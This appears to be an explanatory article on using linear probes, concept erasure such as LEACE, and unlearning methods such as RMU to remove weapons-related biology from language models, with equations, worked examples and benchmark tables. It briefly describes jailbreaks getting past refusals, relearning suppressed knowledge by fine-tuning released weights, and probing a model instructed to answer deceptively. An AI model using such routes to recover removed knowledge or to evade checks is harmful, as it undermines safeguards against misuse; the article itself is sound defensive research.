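# Linear probes for removing hazardous knowledge from language models

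## What linear probes are and how they could remove knowledge

A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept in the numbers a language model computes while it processes text. Researchers have used probes since the mid-2010s to find out what neural networks represent, such as the part of speech of a word or the sentiment of a review. Large language models absorb a lot of technical biology from their training text, and a small part of it could help someone build a biological weapon. Some now hope that if probes can find this knowledge inside a model, they can also help developers remove it.

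### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer changes it a little. An activation is the list, or vector, that the model computes for one token at one layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 numbers, according to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026).

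Each layer has two parts. The attention module moves information between tokens, so that the activation for "bank" comes to reflect whether the sentence concerns a river or a loan. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's vector separately, and much of the retrieval of facts seems to happen there. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each one adds its output to what is already there:

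new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output

Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared channel that all the model's components read from and write to. Because the components only add to the stream, information that one layer writes can persist through many later ones, and a researcher can read or alter it at any point.

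### The probe and its direction

To build a probe, a researcher gathers texts with labels, say 1 for texts that involve the concept and 0 for texts that do not. The researcher runs them through the model and records the activations at one layer, for the last token or as an average over several. The classifier is usually a logistic regression. It has one weight for every number in the activation, which together form a vector w, and one further number b:

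p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, and w·h is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. The function σ converts the total to a number p between 0 and 1, which is used as the probability that the concept is present. Training adjusts w and b to make the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible, and leaves the language model unchanged.

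Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, credit Alain and Bengio with introducing linear probes in 2016. Their team at Google DeepMind used the technique to develop probes that now flag requests for help with cyberattacks in Gemini models. Such a monitor needs little extra compute, since the model computes the activations anyway, but it doesn't remove any of the model's knowledge.

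A probe's score depends only on how far the activation h extends along w, so shifting h at right angles to w doesn't change the score. Dividing w by its length gives a unit vector r, the probe's direction. The dot product r·h, which I will call the reading, measures how far h extends along r.

There is a cheaper way to get a direction. Average the activations of the texts with the concept, average those of the texts without it, and subtract:

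r ∝ (mean of h with the concept) − (mean of h without it)

This difference of means needs no training. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that logistic regression can in principle do better, because it uses every example and so can find a good boundary even where the two averages give a poor one. In practice, the advantage is often small or absent. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compared the two methods on medical questions in four models. The gap was small for every writing style except one, where the difference of means did better in all four models.

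Accuracy can be misleading with either method. A classifier with thousands of weights can fit chance patterns in a few hundred examples, so researchers test it on texts held out of training. Barez and colleagues also recommend a control that Hewitt and Liang devised in 2019, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on randomly labeled inputs and subtract its accuracy from that of the real probe. If the difference is small, the real probe's accuracy may come more from the classifier's ability to fit labels than from information in the model.

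### Ablation and steering

A direction allows a researcher to change activations as well as read them. Ablation deletes the component of an activation that lies along the direction:

h′ = h − (r·h)r

Steering adds a chosen multiple of the direction, where the number α sets the strength and its sign decides which way the activation moves:

h′ = h + αr

In a two-dimensional example, h = (2, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The reading is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Ablation subtracts 2r = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose reading is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Steering with α = −3 adds (−1.8, −2.4) to the original h and gives (0.2, −1.4), whose reading is 0.12 − 1.12 = −1.

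Ablation sets every text's reading to 0, so this probe can no longer distinguish between texts. Steering shifts every reading by the same amount. If it subtracts 3, texts with readings of 2 and −1 now have readings of −1 and −4, and a probe at the same layer would still separate them as well as before if its threshold were also lowered by 3. Steering is meant to change what the later layers compute, and therefore the model's output.

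Ablation also has a limit that doesn't appear in the two-dimensional example. Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so deleting one direction leaves 4,095 others, and some of these may also encode the concept.

### Why remove knowledge when a model can refuse

Developers mostly deal with dangerous questions by training their models to refuse them. But users have found many jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Jailbreaks work because a model that refuses a question still contains the answer. Kramár and colleagues say that current training techniques "are not robust enough" for developers to rely on refusal alone.

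Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses specified knowledge and keeps the rest. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that a jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model no longer has. But much of this knowledge also has good uses. Vaccine researchers, for example, need virology. Li and colleagues suggest that a company could serve the unlearned model to the public and the original to vetted users, which works only as long as the company keeps control of the original.

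An unlearning method needs two collections of text. The forget set contains the knowledge to be removed, and the retain set contains text on which the model should behave as before. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) then pushes the model away from its old behaviour on the forget set while penalising any change on the retain set.

Choosing the retain set is hard. For biology, Li and colleagues used the research papers behind their test questions as the forget set. They also assembled a retain set of general biology papers, but used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead. Unlearning worked better with Wikitext because text too close to the forget set retaught the model the unwanted knowledge. But Wikipedia articles on assorted subjects do little to distinguish dangerous virology from ordinary virology, so they provide little information about where unlearning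 should stop.

### WMDP-Bio

Researchers usually test whether the knowledge is gone with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li and colleagues published together with RMU, an unlearning method that works on activations. WMDP consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in biology (WMDP-Bio), cybersecurity and chemistry.

The WMDP benchmark now has 3,668 questions. That figure appears in the version that Li and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024, and on Scale Labs, a site of the co-developer Scale AI. The launch announcement, the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, gives 4,157. A later revision cut WMDP-Bio from 1,520 questions to 1,273, so results from the first weeks after the launch come from a slightly different test than later results.

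The test is called a "proxy" because it asks about knowledge that is a precursor, neighbour or component of the hazardous kind. A public exam on how to make a biological weapon would itself be dangerous. Specialists wrote the questions, at least two experts from different organisations checked each one, and reviewers removed anything they considered sensitive. Two more experts then checked every biology and chemistry question for sensitive material, and lawyers assessed the whole set against US export controls.

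The review flagged 122 biology questions as sensitive, and Li and colleagues kept them private and used them to test whether WMDP-Bio is a good proxy for such questions. For two models, scores on the public and private questions roughly matched, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public score carries over to more sensitive questions of the same type. It is weaker evidence about whether a model could help anyone make a weapon. Li and colleagues warn that a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine the information it holds into a working sequence of steps.

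A model's answer is whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gives the highest probability. A model without the relevant knowledge scores 25% on average by guessing. With 1,273 questions, the standard error is about 1.2 percentage points, so a score of 27% is hard to distinguish from guessing, but 30% is fairly easy.

A model can also score 25% because unlearning has damaged it. If its activations are so scrambled that it produces noise, its choice of letter doesn't depend on the question, and it is right a quarter of the time. A model that always answers A also scores about 25% if the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters. A low score on WMDP-Bio therefore means little until we know how unlearning affected the rest of the model.

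To check that a model keeps its general knowledge, researchers use MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test on which guessing also gives a score of 25%. They want the model's score to fall towards 25% on WMDP-Bio and not to fall on MMLU. This arrangement remains common in late 2026. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses the WMDP papers as its forget set, Wikitext as its retain set and MMLU to measure the damage.

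Unlearning can badly damage a model without a large drop on MMLU, which is a multiple-choice test. Li and colleagues tried an older unlearning method called SCRUB on Zephyr-7B, a small open model. WMDP-Bio accuracy fell from 63.7% to 43.8%, and MMLU from 58.1% to 51.2%, which looks like a tolerable loss. But the model could barely hold a conversation afterward, and its score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades a model's replies in conversation, fell from 7.33 to 1.43.

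### Suppression and removal

If a model scores 25% on WMDP-Bio but otherwise performs normally, its hazardous knowledge may have been either suppressed or removed. Suppression means that the model no longer expresses the knowledge but still holds it in recoverable form. Removal means that the knowledge is gone, so restoring it takes about as much effort as teaching it to a model that never had it.

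Multiple-choice scores cannot distinguish removal from suppression because they measure only the model's outputs. A better test is to fine-tune the model further and see how readily the knowledge returns, a process researchers call relearning. If a little training restores a lot of the knowledge, the unlearning only suppressed it.

Removing knowledge rather than suppressing it matters most when a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them as much as they like to undo suppression, so only removal offers lasting protection. People who can only send prompts to a company's server have limited means of undoing suppression.

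### Three jobs for a probe

A probe could help to locate the knowledge, to guide its removal, and to check the result.

To locate knowledge in a model, a researcher trains a probe at each layer and compares how well the probes perform. Barez and colleagues count this among the proper uses of probes, along with auditing a model for sensitive information. The labels affect what a probe detects. A probe trained to separate texts about biological weapons from other texts detects the topic, which a model may represent clearly even if it holds no more knowledge of the subject than a newspaper reader has. To detect the knowledge itself, the probe has to predict facts, such as which of four answers to a question is correct. Barez and colleagues also caution that models often store the same information in several places, so the layer where a probe performs best may hold only part of it.

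To guide removal, a researcher targets the probe's direction. The simplest way is to ablate it or steer against it while the model runs. One experiment, for example, steered Google's small Gemma-2-2B model away from a bioweapons direction. Neither method changes the weights, so anyone who has them can run the model without the intervention and get the old behaviour back. By the definitions above, both methods are therefore suppression, however well they work. Removal would require changing the weights, and a probe can help with this by providing a score for fine-tuning to lower.

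To check the result, a researcher trains a new probe on the unlearned model. Fine-tuning can rotate the directions in which a model represents things, so an old probe may fail even if the knowledge remains. If the new probe predicts the right answers to questions that the model gets wrong, the knowledge is still there. If it fails, the conclusion is much weaker, because the knowledge may be gone or may remain in a form that no linear classifier can read. Barez and colleagues list low probe accuracy among the results that do not show that a property is absent.

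### Readable is not the same as used

The difficulty for all three jobs is that a probe shows that information is available in an activation, but not that the model uses it. A layer can pass along information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. The probe may also have learned to detect something that often occurs with the concept, such as the rare words in technical papers, rather than the concept itself.

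*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (February 2026) gives an example of a model holding information that it does not use. In one setting, a linear probe on the final layer found the right answer in 73.9% of the trials that the model had answered incorrectly, compared with about 2% for random guessing.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined which components of a probe the model relies on. Their probe reads whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation into many simpler features, and ranked the features by how closely each one lines up with the probe's direction, then by how sensitive the model's True or False answer is to it. The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common, which is far more than chance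 would produce but still a small minority.

They then deleted features in sets of 16. Removing a set that was high in both rankings flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements. Removing a set that was high only in the probe's ranking flipped 6%, and removing a random set flipped 1%. Yet the probe-only features moved the probe's reading about five times as far as the features high in both rankings. Tiwari and colleagues studied truth in a single model, and weapons biology may behave differently. But the result shows how an unlearning method that aimed only at a probe's reading could lower that reading and leave most of the behaviour in place.

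Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the models' middle layers, probes recovered little information about the count from certain activations, but swapping those activations changed the model's answer. If language models hold some facts in this way, a probe would overlook them.

Intervening on the model can test whether it uses the information a probe has found. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues proposed in 2021, ablates that information and measures how the model's performance on a task changes. For hazardous knowledge, the task could be WMDP-Bio, with MMLU alongside to check that the ablation has not simply damaged the model. A clear drop on WMDP-Bio alone would mean that the model was using the information. No drop would be inconclusive, since the model may have a second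 copy of the information elsewhere or another route to the same answer.

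## Erasing a concept so that no linear probe can find it

Ablating a probe's direction makes that probe useless, but a new probe trained on the edited activations often works. Concept erasure edits the activations so that new probes fail too. LEACE (LEAst-squares Concept Erasure), a formula introduced in 2023, does this exactly for linear probes. Because it comes with a proof, it is a good test of how much linear erasure could do about hazardous knowledge.

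### Removing one direction after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP) in *Null It Out*. INLP trains a linear probe, ablates its direction from every activation, and repeats both steps on the resulting activations until no probe does better than guessing.

Ablating one probe's direction is rarely enough, because a trained probe's weights usually don't point straight from one class average to the other. Suppose one coordinate contains the label plus some noise, and a second contains only the same noise. A good probe subtracts part of the second coordinate from the first, so its weights tilt away from the line between the averages. Ablating along this tilted direction removes only part of the difference between the averages, and the next probe can use the rest.

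Erasing a concept with INLP can be slow. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used INLP to erase a label for whether a model's answer is correct, and measured success by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In GPT-2, the first ablation lowered the AUC on the training data only from 1.00 to 0.94. After 32 rounds, the AUC in five models was still between 0.58 and 0.75. RLACE, a rival method that searches for the best projection by optimisation, brought it to about 0.5 in all five.

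In their main test, Ravfogel and colleagues used GloVe word embeddings, which are fixed vectors for words, and labeled each word as leaning male or female. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly at first, but its accuracy fell to 49.3% after 35 rounds of INLP. Ten rounds of INLP, which chooses its directions from data, lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked directions, such as "he" minus "she", lowered it only to 80.7%.

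Each extra round also deletes information unrelated to the label. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah et al., 2022) found that a single ablation along the difference of means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the remaining structure less. The proof behind LEACE shows why one ablation can work as well as many.

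### When no linear probe beats a constant guess

Activations linearly guard a label if no linear classifier can predict the label better than a classifier that ignores the activations and always makes the same guess. Ravfogel and colleagues measured "better" by accuracy, while Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, used loss, the average penalty that training minimises. The loss must be convex, meaning that the penalty for an average of several scores is never more than the average of their penalties. The loss used in logistic regression is convex. With this loss-based definition, activations guard a label exactly when every class has the same mean activation.

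To prove this for two classes, let m₁ and m₀ be the class means, and let s = w·h + b be the classifier's score.

Suppose the class means m₁ and m₀ are equal. Then the average score is the same in both classes, since it is w·m₁ + b in class 1 and w·m₀ + b in class 0. Because the penalty is convex, its average within each class is at least the penalty for giving every text in that class the average score. The classifier therefore does no better than a constant guess that gives every text that score.

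Now suppose the means differ. Take logistic regression and start from the best constant guess, where w = 0 and the predicted probability is π, the share of texts in class 1. With z standing for the label (1 or 0), the slope of the average loss with respect to w is

average of (π − z)h = π(1 − π)(m₀ − m₁)

This is not zero, so moving w slightly towards m₁ − m₀ lowers the loss. A linear classifier then beats the constant guess, so the activations do not guard the label.

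A single ablation along m₁ − m₀ closes the gap between the means completely, so it is enough to guard a two-class label.

The guarantee is about loss rather than accuracy, which matters in unusual cases. Suppose class A has ten texts, nine with a reading of 1 and one with a reading of −9, and class B has ten texts, nine with a reading of −1 and one with a reading of 9. Both classes average 0, so the readings guard the label, yet a threshold at 0 classifies 18 of the 20 texts correctly. Logistic regression would not find that threshold, because the two outliers would add too much to its loss. The guarantee therefore covers probes trained in the usual way, but not every possible threshold.

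### The LEACE formula

Many edits equalise the class means. Replacing every activation with zeros would do it. LEACE is the linear edit (with a constant shift allowed) that does it with the smallest average squared change to the activations. It needs the mean activation μ, the covariance matrix Σ of the activations, and the vector c, which holds the covariance of each coordinate with the label. For two classes c = π(1 − π)(m₁ − m₀), so it points along the difference of means and is zero when the means are equal. The formula is

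h′ = h − W⁻¹PW(h − μ), where W = Σ^(−1/2)

and P projects onto the direction Wc. It works in three steps:

1. **Whiten.** Subtract μ and multiply by W. Every direction now has a variance of 1, and the coordinates no longer correlate with each other.
2. **Project.** Find the component along Wc, which is the only direction in the whitened space that correlates with the label.
3. **Unwhiten.** Multiply that component by W⁻¹ to return it to the original space, and subtract it from h.

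Take two-dimensional activations with a mean of zero, covariance Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and c = (1, 0). The label correlates only with the first coordinate, but the two coordinates correlate with each other. Whitening turns the point (2, 2) into about (1.155, 1.155) and turns c into Wc, which is about (0.789, −0.211). In this example, the component of the whitened point along Wc equals Wc, so unwhitening it gives (1, 0). LEACE subtracts this from the original point, which moves (2, 2) to (1, 2).

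An orthogonal projection, or ordinary ablation along c, would set the first coordinate to zero and give (0, 2). Both edits prevent linear probes from finding the label. LEACE replaces the first coordinate with half of the second, which is the best linear estimate of the first coordinate from information unrelated to the label. The mean squared change over all activations is 1.5 for LEACE and 2 for the orthogonal projection.

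INLP does worse in this example. Its first probe has weights proportional to (2, −1), and ablating that direction moves every point onto the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2). Positions on this line still correlate with the label, so a second round ablates that direction too, which moves every activation to (0, 0). The mean squared change is 4.

For two classes, the formula can also be written with v = Σ⁻¹c, which is proportional to the weights of a least-squares probe:

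h′ = h − [v·(h − μ) / v·c] c

LEACE uses the probe to set how far each activation moves and the difference of means to set the direction, whereas INLP uses the probe to set both.

Unlike an orthogonal projection, LEACE can make activations longer. In early experiments that applied it to several layers at once, activations in some models grew until the output was NaN ("not a number"). Belrose and colleagues fixed this by blending LEACE with an orthogonal projection wherever LEACE alone would increase the total variance. The blend still guarantees that no linear probe can find the concept.

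### Erasing gender from biographies

Belrose and colleagues tested the formula on short biographies labelled with gender and profession. They erased gender from the final-layer activation that BERT, an older language model, uses to summarise a text. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

The profession classifier also became less biased. The measure of bias was the gap between how often it correctly identified the men and the women in each profession. The typical gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when the classifier was retrained on the erased activations.

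A likely reason is that LEACE equalises the means over the whole dataset, but not within each profession. Ravfogel and colleagues had warned that a label hidden across all biographies might still be readable among nurses alone. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) treats erasure across the whole dataset and erasure within each class of the main task as separate conditions. In biology, likewise, erasing a label for dangerous research across all text would not guarantee that the label is unreadable within virology papers, where it matters most.

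### Concept scrubbing

Erasing a concept at one layer may achieve little if later layers can recompute it. Belrose and colleagues therefore applied LEACE at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fitted the formula at the first layer, applied it, ran the edited activations through to the next layer, and fitted it again there. Because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive, formulas fitted separately on the unedited model might leave some of the concept in place.

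INLP is too destructive a way to erase a concept. To hide an 18-way part-of-speech label at a single layer of BERT, INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a probe could still do better than always guessing the most common label. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. In tests of where BERT uses part-of-speech information, INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so the INLP result may partly reflect damage to unrelated information.

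The main scrubbing experiment used three LLaMA models from Meta and four Pythia models from EleutherAI. An automatic tagger labelled each word's part of speech. The researchers fitted LEACE on about 4 million tokens and measured how well the models predicted another 4 million. The table gives the results in bits per byte, a logarithmic form of perplexity, where lower is better. As a control, the researchers deleted a random subspace with as many dimensions as the concept's. SAL is an earlier method that also keeps linear probes from recovering the label, but it uses an orthogonal projection.

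| Model | No edit | Random subspace | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

Scrubbing part-of-speech information badly damaged every model, while deleting random subspaces did very little. Belrose and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the models rely on linearly encoded parts of speech. I think the control is a bit weak, since a random subspace may contain much less of the activations' variance than the subspace LEACE removes. Some of the damage could come from deleting high-variance directions, whatever they encode.

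The size of the damage is also a reason for caution about unlearning. A predictor that uses only token frequencies would score 2.66 on the Pythia data, and three of the four Pythia models did worse than that after scrubbing. Grammar is an extreme case, because a model needs it in every sentence. Dangerous biology should matter in far fewer texts, but it overlaps with ordinary biology, and LEACE protects other information only by keeping the squared change to the model's representations small.

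Belrose and colleagues asked for follow-up experiments on much narrower concepts. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) scrubbed syntactic features from a small model. They had trained it from scratch to translate English into Japanese or to convert sentences into logical forms. Some targets were as narrow as phrases that modify an indirect object, like "in the room" in "gave the girl in the room a hat". Removing syntactic structure in general made the model much worse at handling such phrases in positions it had not seen in training. So scrubbing can show that a model uses a fairly specific feature, but these features are still grammatical labels that a program can assign to every word.

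### Equal means can hide a readable concept

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose class A consists of the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class B of (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have a mean of (0, 0), so c is zero and LEACE leaves every point unchanged. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 in class A and −1 in class B, so a classifier that multiplies them can tell the classes apart.

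The later layers of a language model could separate them as well, because MLPs are not linear. Two simple neurons are enough:

max(0, x + y) + max(0, −x − y)

This sum is 2 for class A and 0 for class B. So a concept that no linear probe can find at one layer can become linearly readable at the next. Scrubbing the next layer would remove it there, but the MLP may already have used it by then.

This also happens with real data. The 35 rounds of INLP on word embeddings reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to 49.3%, but when Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small neural network on the resulting vectors, it recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) accordingly describes its own LEACE results on three models as reduced linear accessibility, "not absence of semantic information".

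One response is to equalise the classes' covariances as well as their means. This would remove the difference in the example above, where the coordinates have a covariance of 1 in class A and −1 in class B. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, derived such a method, called QLEACE, and trained image classifiers on the edited data. LEACE consistently slowed learning, but QLEACE sometimes backfired because it transforms each class differently, which can leave traces of the class. Two modern types of network learned to exploit these traces after about 16 passes through the data, and ended with a lower loss than networks trained on unedited images. Quirke and Belrose conclude that the known quadratic methods "are unreliable and should be used with caution".

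Another response is to train nonlinear classifiers and remove what they find. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) does this repeatedly. To spare other concepts, it restricts each edit to directions in which natural activations vary. Its best version begins with LEACE. In tests on 13 language models with three text concepts, and on images, it beat earlier nonlinear methods under the same limits on side effects.

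The guarantee for linear probes doesn't extend to nonlinear classifiers, which might still find the concept. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no harmless edit can defeat every nonlinear classifier unless the researcher knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, activations could hold the information in encrypted form.

### A topic label is not a body of facts

Even a method that perfectly erased both linear and nonlinear information about a concept would need a label to define that concept. For hazardous biology, an obvious choice is "this text is about pathogens". Texts for this label are easy to collect, and because it has two classes, LEACE would remove only one dimension per layer.

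But "a virus causes measles" and "a parasite causes measles" are both about pathogens, so they have the same label. Deleting the information that separates texts about pathogens from other texts therefore leaves the difference between the true statement and the false one.

Erasing the topic might still lower a model's score on WMDP-Bio if the model uses the topic to retrieve the relevant facts. But this would only suppress the facts, which would remain in the model's weights.

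The letter of the correct answer is a poor label because it means something different in every question, and erasing it would also stop the model from answering harmless multiple-choice questions, including those in MMLU. Labeling statements as true or false would cover everything the model knows, about vaccines as well as weapons. Giving each fact its own label would be more precise, but WMDP-Bio alone has 1,273 questions. Erasing one direction for each could remove nearly a third of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B, and the questions are only a sample of the subject. Training a model against probes that decode whole answers avoids labeling each fact separately, but it replaces the erasure formula with training.

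Research on unlearning facts has mostly looked at the weights instead. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes removing knowledge from removing attributes or biases. Its method edits MLP weights, since earlier research suggests that these layers work like a memory, with patterns in the activation calling up stored information. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) found that token embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before the first layer, also hold knowledge about a concept, so editing the MLP weights alone is not enough. Editing the embeddings as well improved erasure and made relearning harder.

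### Attempts on hazardous knowledge

No published experiment seems to have applied LEACE itself to WMDP-Bio or any other body of hazardous knowledge. Nag, Das and colleagues (2026), in *MPSelectTune*, argue that such methods do not carry over directly to models that people use through prompts, because how much a model reveals about a concept depends on the prompt, and the relation between its activations and its answers is unclear. They used WMDP-Bio as one of their targets, but fine-tuned the model instead of erasing a subspace. Gandikota and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, also fine-tuned, so the "erasing" in their title is not linear erasure. They brought several models close to the 25% expected from guessing on WMDP-Bio and kept MMLU scores high.

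The closest attempt is LOCUS, which Das and Roy (2026) present in *Where, What, and How to Forget* and motivate partly by LEACE. LOCUS pairs each hazardous prompt with a harmless one on the same topic, and swaps activations between the two to find the parts of the model that matter most for the hazardous answer. In those parts, it finds the few directions along which the paired activations differ most, and excludes any overlap with directions important for general tasks. Unlike scrubbing, it then permanently changes the weights so that the model responds less to the remaining directions, and fine-tunes the model to weaken other routes to the answer.

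Qwen3-8B's accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell from 64.8% to 37.8%, which is still well above guessing, and the model kept 95.8% of its performance on general benchmarks. When Das and Roy varied the number of directions, WMDP accuracy was about 52.4% with one direction, 41.0% with eight and 40.1% with sixteen.

Eight directions are unlikely to contain all the facts that the questions test. Since each pair shares a topic and differs in intent, the directions more plausibly encode something that hazardous questions have in common, which the model uses when it answers them. If so, LOCUS interferes with access to many facts at once and leaves at least some of them in the weights. This would fit Das and Roy's finding that sufficiently strong fine-tuning partly restored the capability.

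## Weapons-related knowledge and the linear probe as a check on its removal

The best-known attempt to unlearn weapons-related biology also works on activations and predates LOCUS by two years. In March 2024, Li and colleagues released the WMDP benchmark along with an unlearning method called CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning). They soon replaced CUT with RMU, which researchers still use as a baseline for newer methods. They used linear probes only after unlearning, to check whether the models still contained the knowledge.

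### From a "novice" direction to a random one

CUT starts from a direction meant to separate novices from experts. To find it, Li and colleagues prompted the model to act as a novice and as an expert in the hazardous topic categories of WMDP-Bio, then subtracted the expert activations from the novice ones to get a control vector. Fine-tuning then moved the model's activations on the forget set far along this vector, so that it would process hazardous text more as a novice would. Steering makes a similar shift while the model runs, but CUT builds the shift into the weights and is meant to confine it to hazardous text.

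RMU replaces the control vector with a random direction u. Li and colleagues draw each entry at random between 0 and 1, scale the vector to length 1, and keep the same u throughout training. The training minimises a combination of two losses at one chosen layer ℓ:

forget loss = average of ‖h − cu‖² over the tokens of the forget set

retain loss = average of ‖h − h₀‖² over the tokens of the retain set

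total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

Here h is the activation in the model being trained, h₀ is the original model's activation for the same token, and ‖·‖² is the squared length of a vector. c sets the length of the target vector, and α sets the weight of the retain loss. The forget loss pushes the activations of all tokens in hazardous text towards the same point, cu, while the retain loss keeps the activations on ordinary text close to their original values.

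Suppose two hazardous tokens have activations (2, 1) and (1, 3), with u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10. The target for both is (6, 8). The squared distances are 16 + 49 = 65 and 25 + 25 = 50, so the forget loss, which is their mean, is 57.5. If training brought the loss to zero, both activations would be (6, 8), and the two tokens could not be told apart from their activations.

Li and colleagues needed to update only layer ℓ and the two layers before it. With CUT, they changed only the MLPs, because they reasoned that MLPs encode the model's knowledge. They had to tune the balance between the losses separately for each model. For CUT, they set α to 5,000 for Zephyr-7B and to 7 for Yi-34B, a larger open model.

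A random direction may work because later layers have difficulty processing very long activations from the earlier layers, as Li and colleagues' experiments suggested. If so, the target's length matters much more than its meaning, and the prompts about novices and experts are unnecessary. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* gives some support to this explanation by showing that, in a model unlearned with RMU, activations on the forget set had abnormal lengths through all the later layers. This may be why the model writes less fluently about the forgotten subject.

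RMU's success is weak evidence against the idea that a probe's direction could guide removal. The direction RMU uses contains no information about biology, yet it works about as well as one built from prompts about the hazardous subjects. The forget set alone determines which texts the training disrupts.

### How far the scores fell

The table gives results for CUT, from the initial release, and for RMU, from the revised version with fewer questions. Mixtral-8x7B is another open model. Each cell gives the WMDP-Bio or MMLU score, as a percentage, before and after unlearning both biology and cybersecurity.

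| Method | Model | WMDP-Bio | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUT | Zephyr-7B | 65.5 → 29.3 | 58.5 → 57.0 | 7.33 → 7.20 |
| CUT | Yi-34B | 76.3 → 30.9 | 72.9 → 69.0 | 7.65 → 7.11 |
| RMU | Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| RMU | Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| RMU | Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

Both methods greatly reduced the WMDP-Bio scores and only slightly lowered scores on the other tests. The older methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B did much worse. For example, SSD, which dampens the weights that matter most for the forget set, left WMDP-Bio at 50.2% and cut MMLU to 40.7%.

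The unlearned models scored slightly above chance. With 1,273 questions, RMU's 31.2% on Zephyr-7B is about five standard errors above the 25% expected from guessing. If a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest, a score of 63.7% means it knows about 52% of them, and 31.2% means it knows about 8%. Some of that 8% could come from clues in the wording of the options.

Other researchers got similar results on the same models. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) reports that after RMU, WMDP-Bio scores were 29.7% for Zephyr-7B, 31.0% for Yi-34B and 32.0% for Mixtral-8x7B, while MMLU scores fell by less than two points. Scores on the chemistry questions, which RMU did not target, barely changed.

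RMU did less well on newer models. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* reports that RMU lowered Llama3-8B's WMDP-Bio score from 71.2% to 49.4%, but also lowered the model's MMLU score by about as much, from 62.1% to 40.1%. On the instruction-tuned version of Llama3-8B, WMDP-Bio fell to 46.2% and MMLU fell from 63.7% to 56.5%. The paper tested RMU as a baseline for a rival method, so more careful tuning might have improved its results. Still, a developer cannot assume that settings that work on one model will work on another.

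### The loss of ordinary virology

The overall drop in MMLU is small, but scores in one subject fell sharply. With CUT, Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU's introductory virology questions fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, slightly below chance, and Yi-34B's fell from 56.6% to 27.7%. Zephyr-7B's score on college biology barely changed, from 65.3% to 64.6%. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so a drop this large in one lowers an equally weighted average by only about half a point. Li and colleagues report that RMU also greatly reduced virology scores, and conclude that it "unlearns too much".

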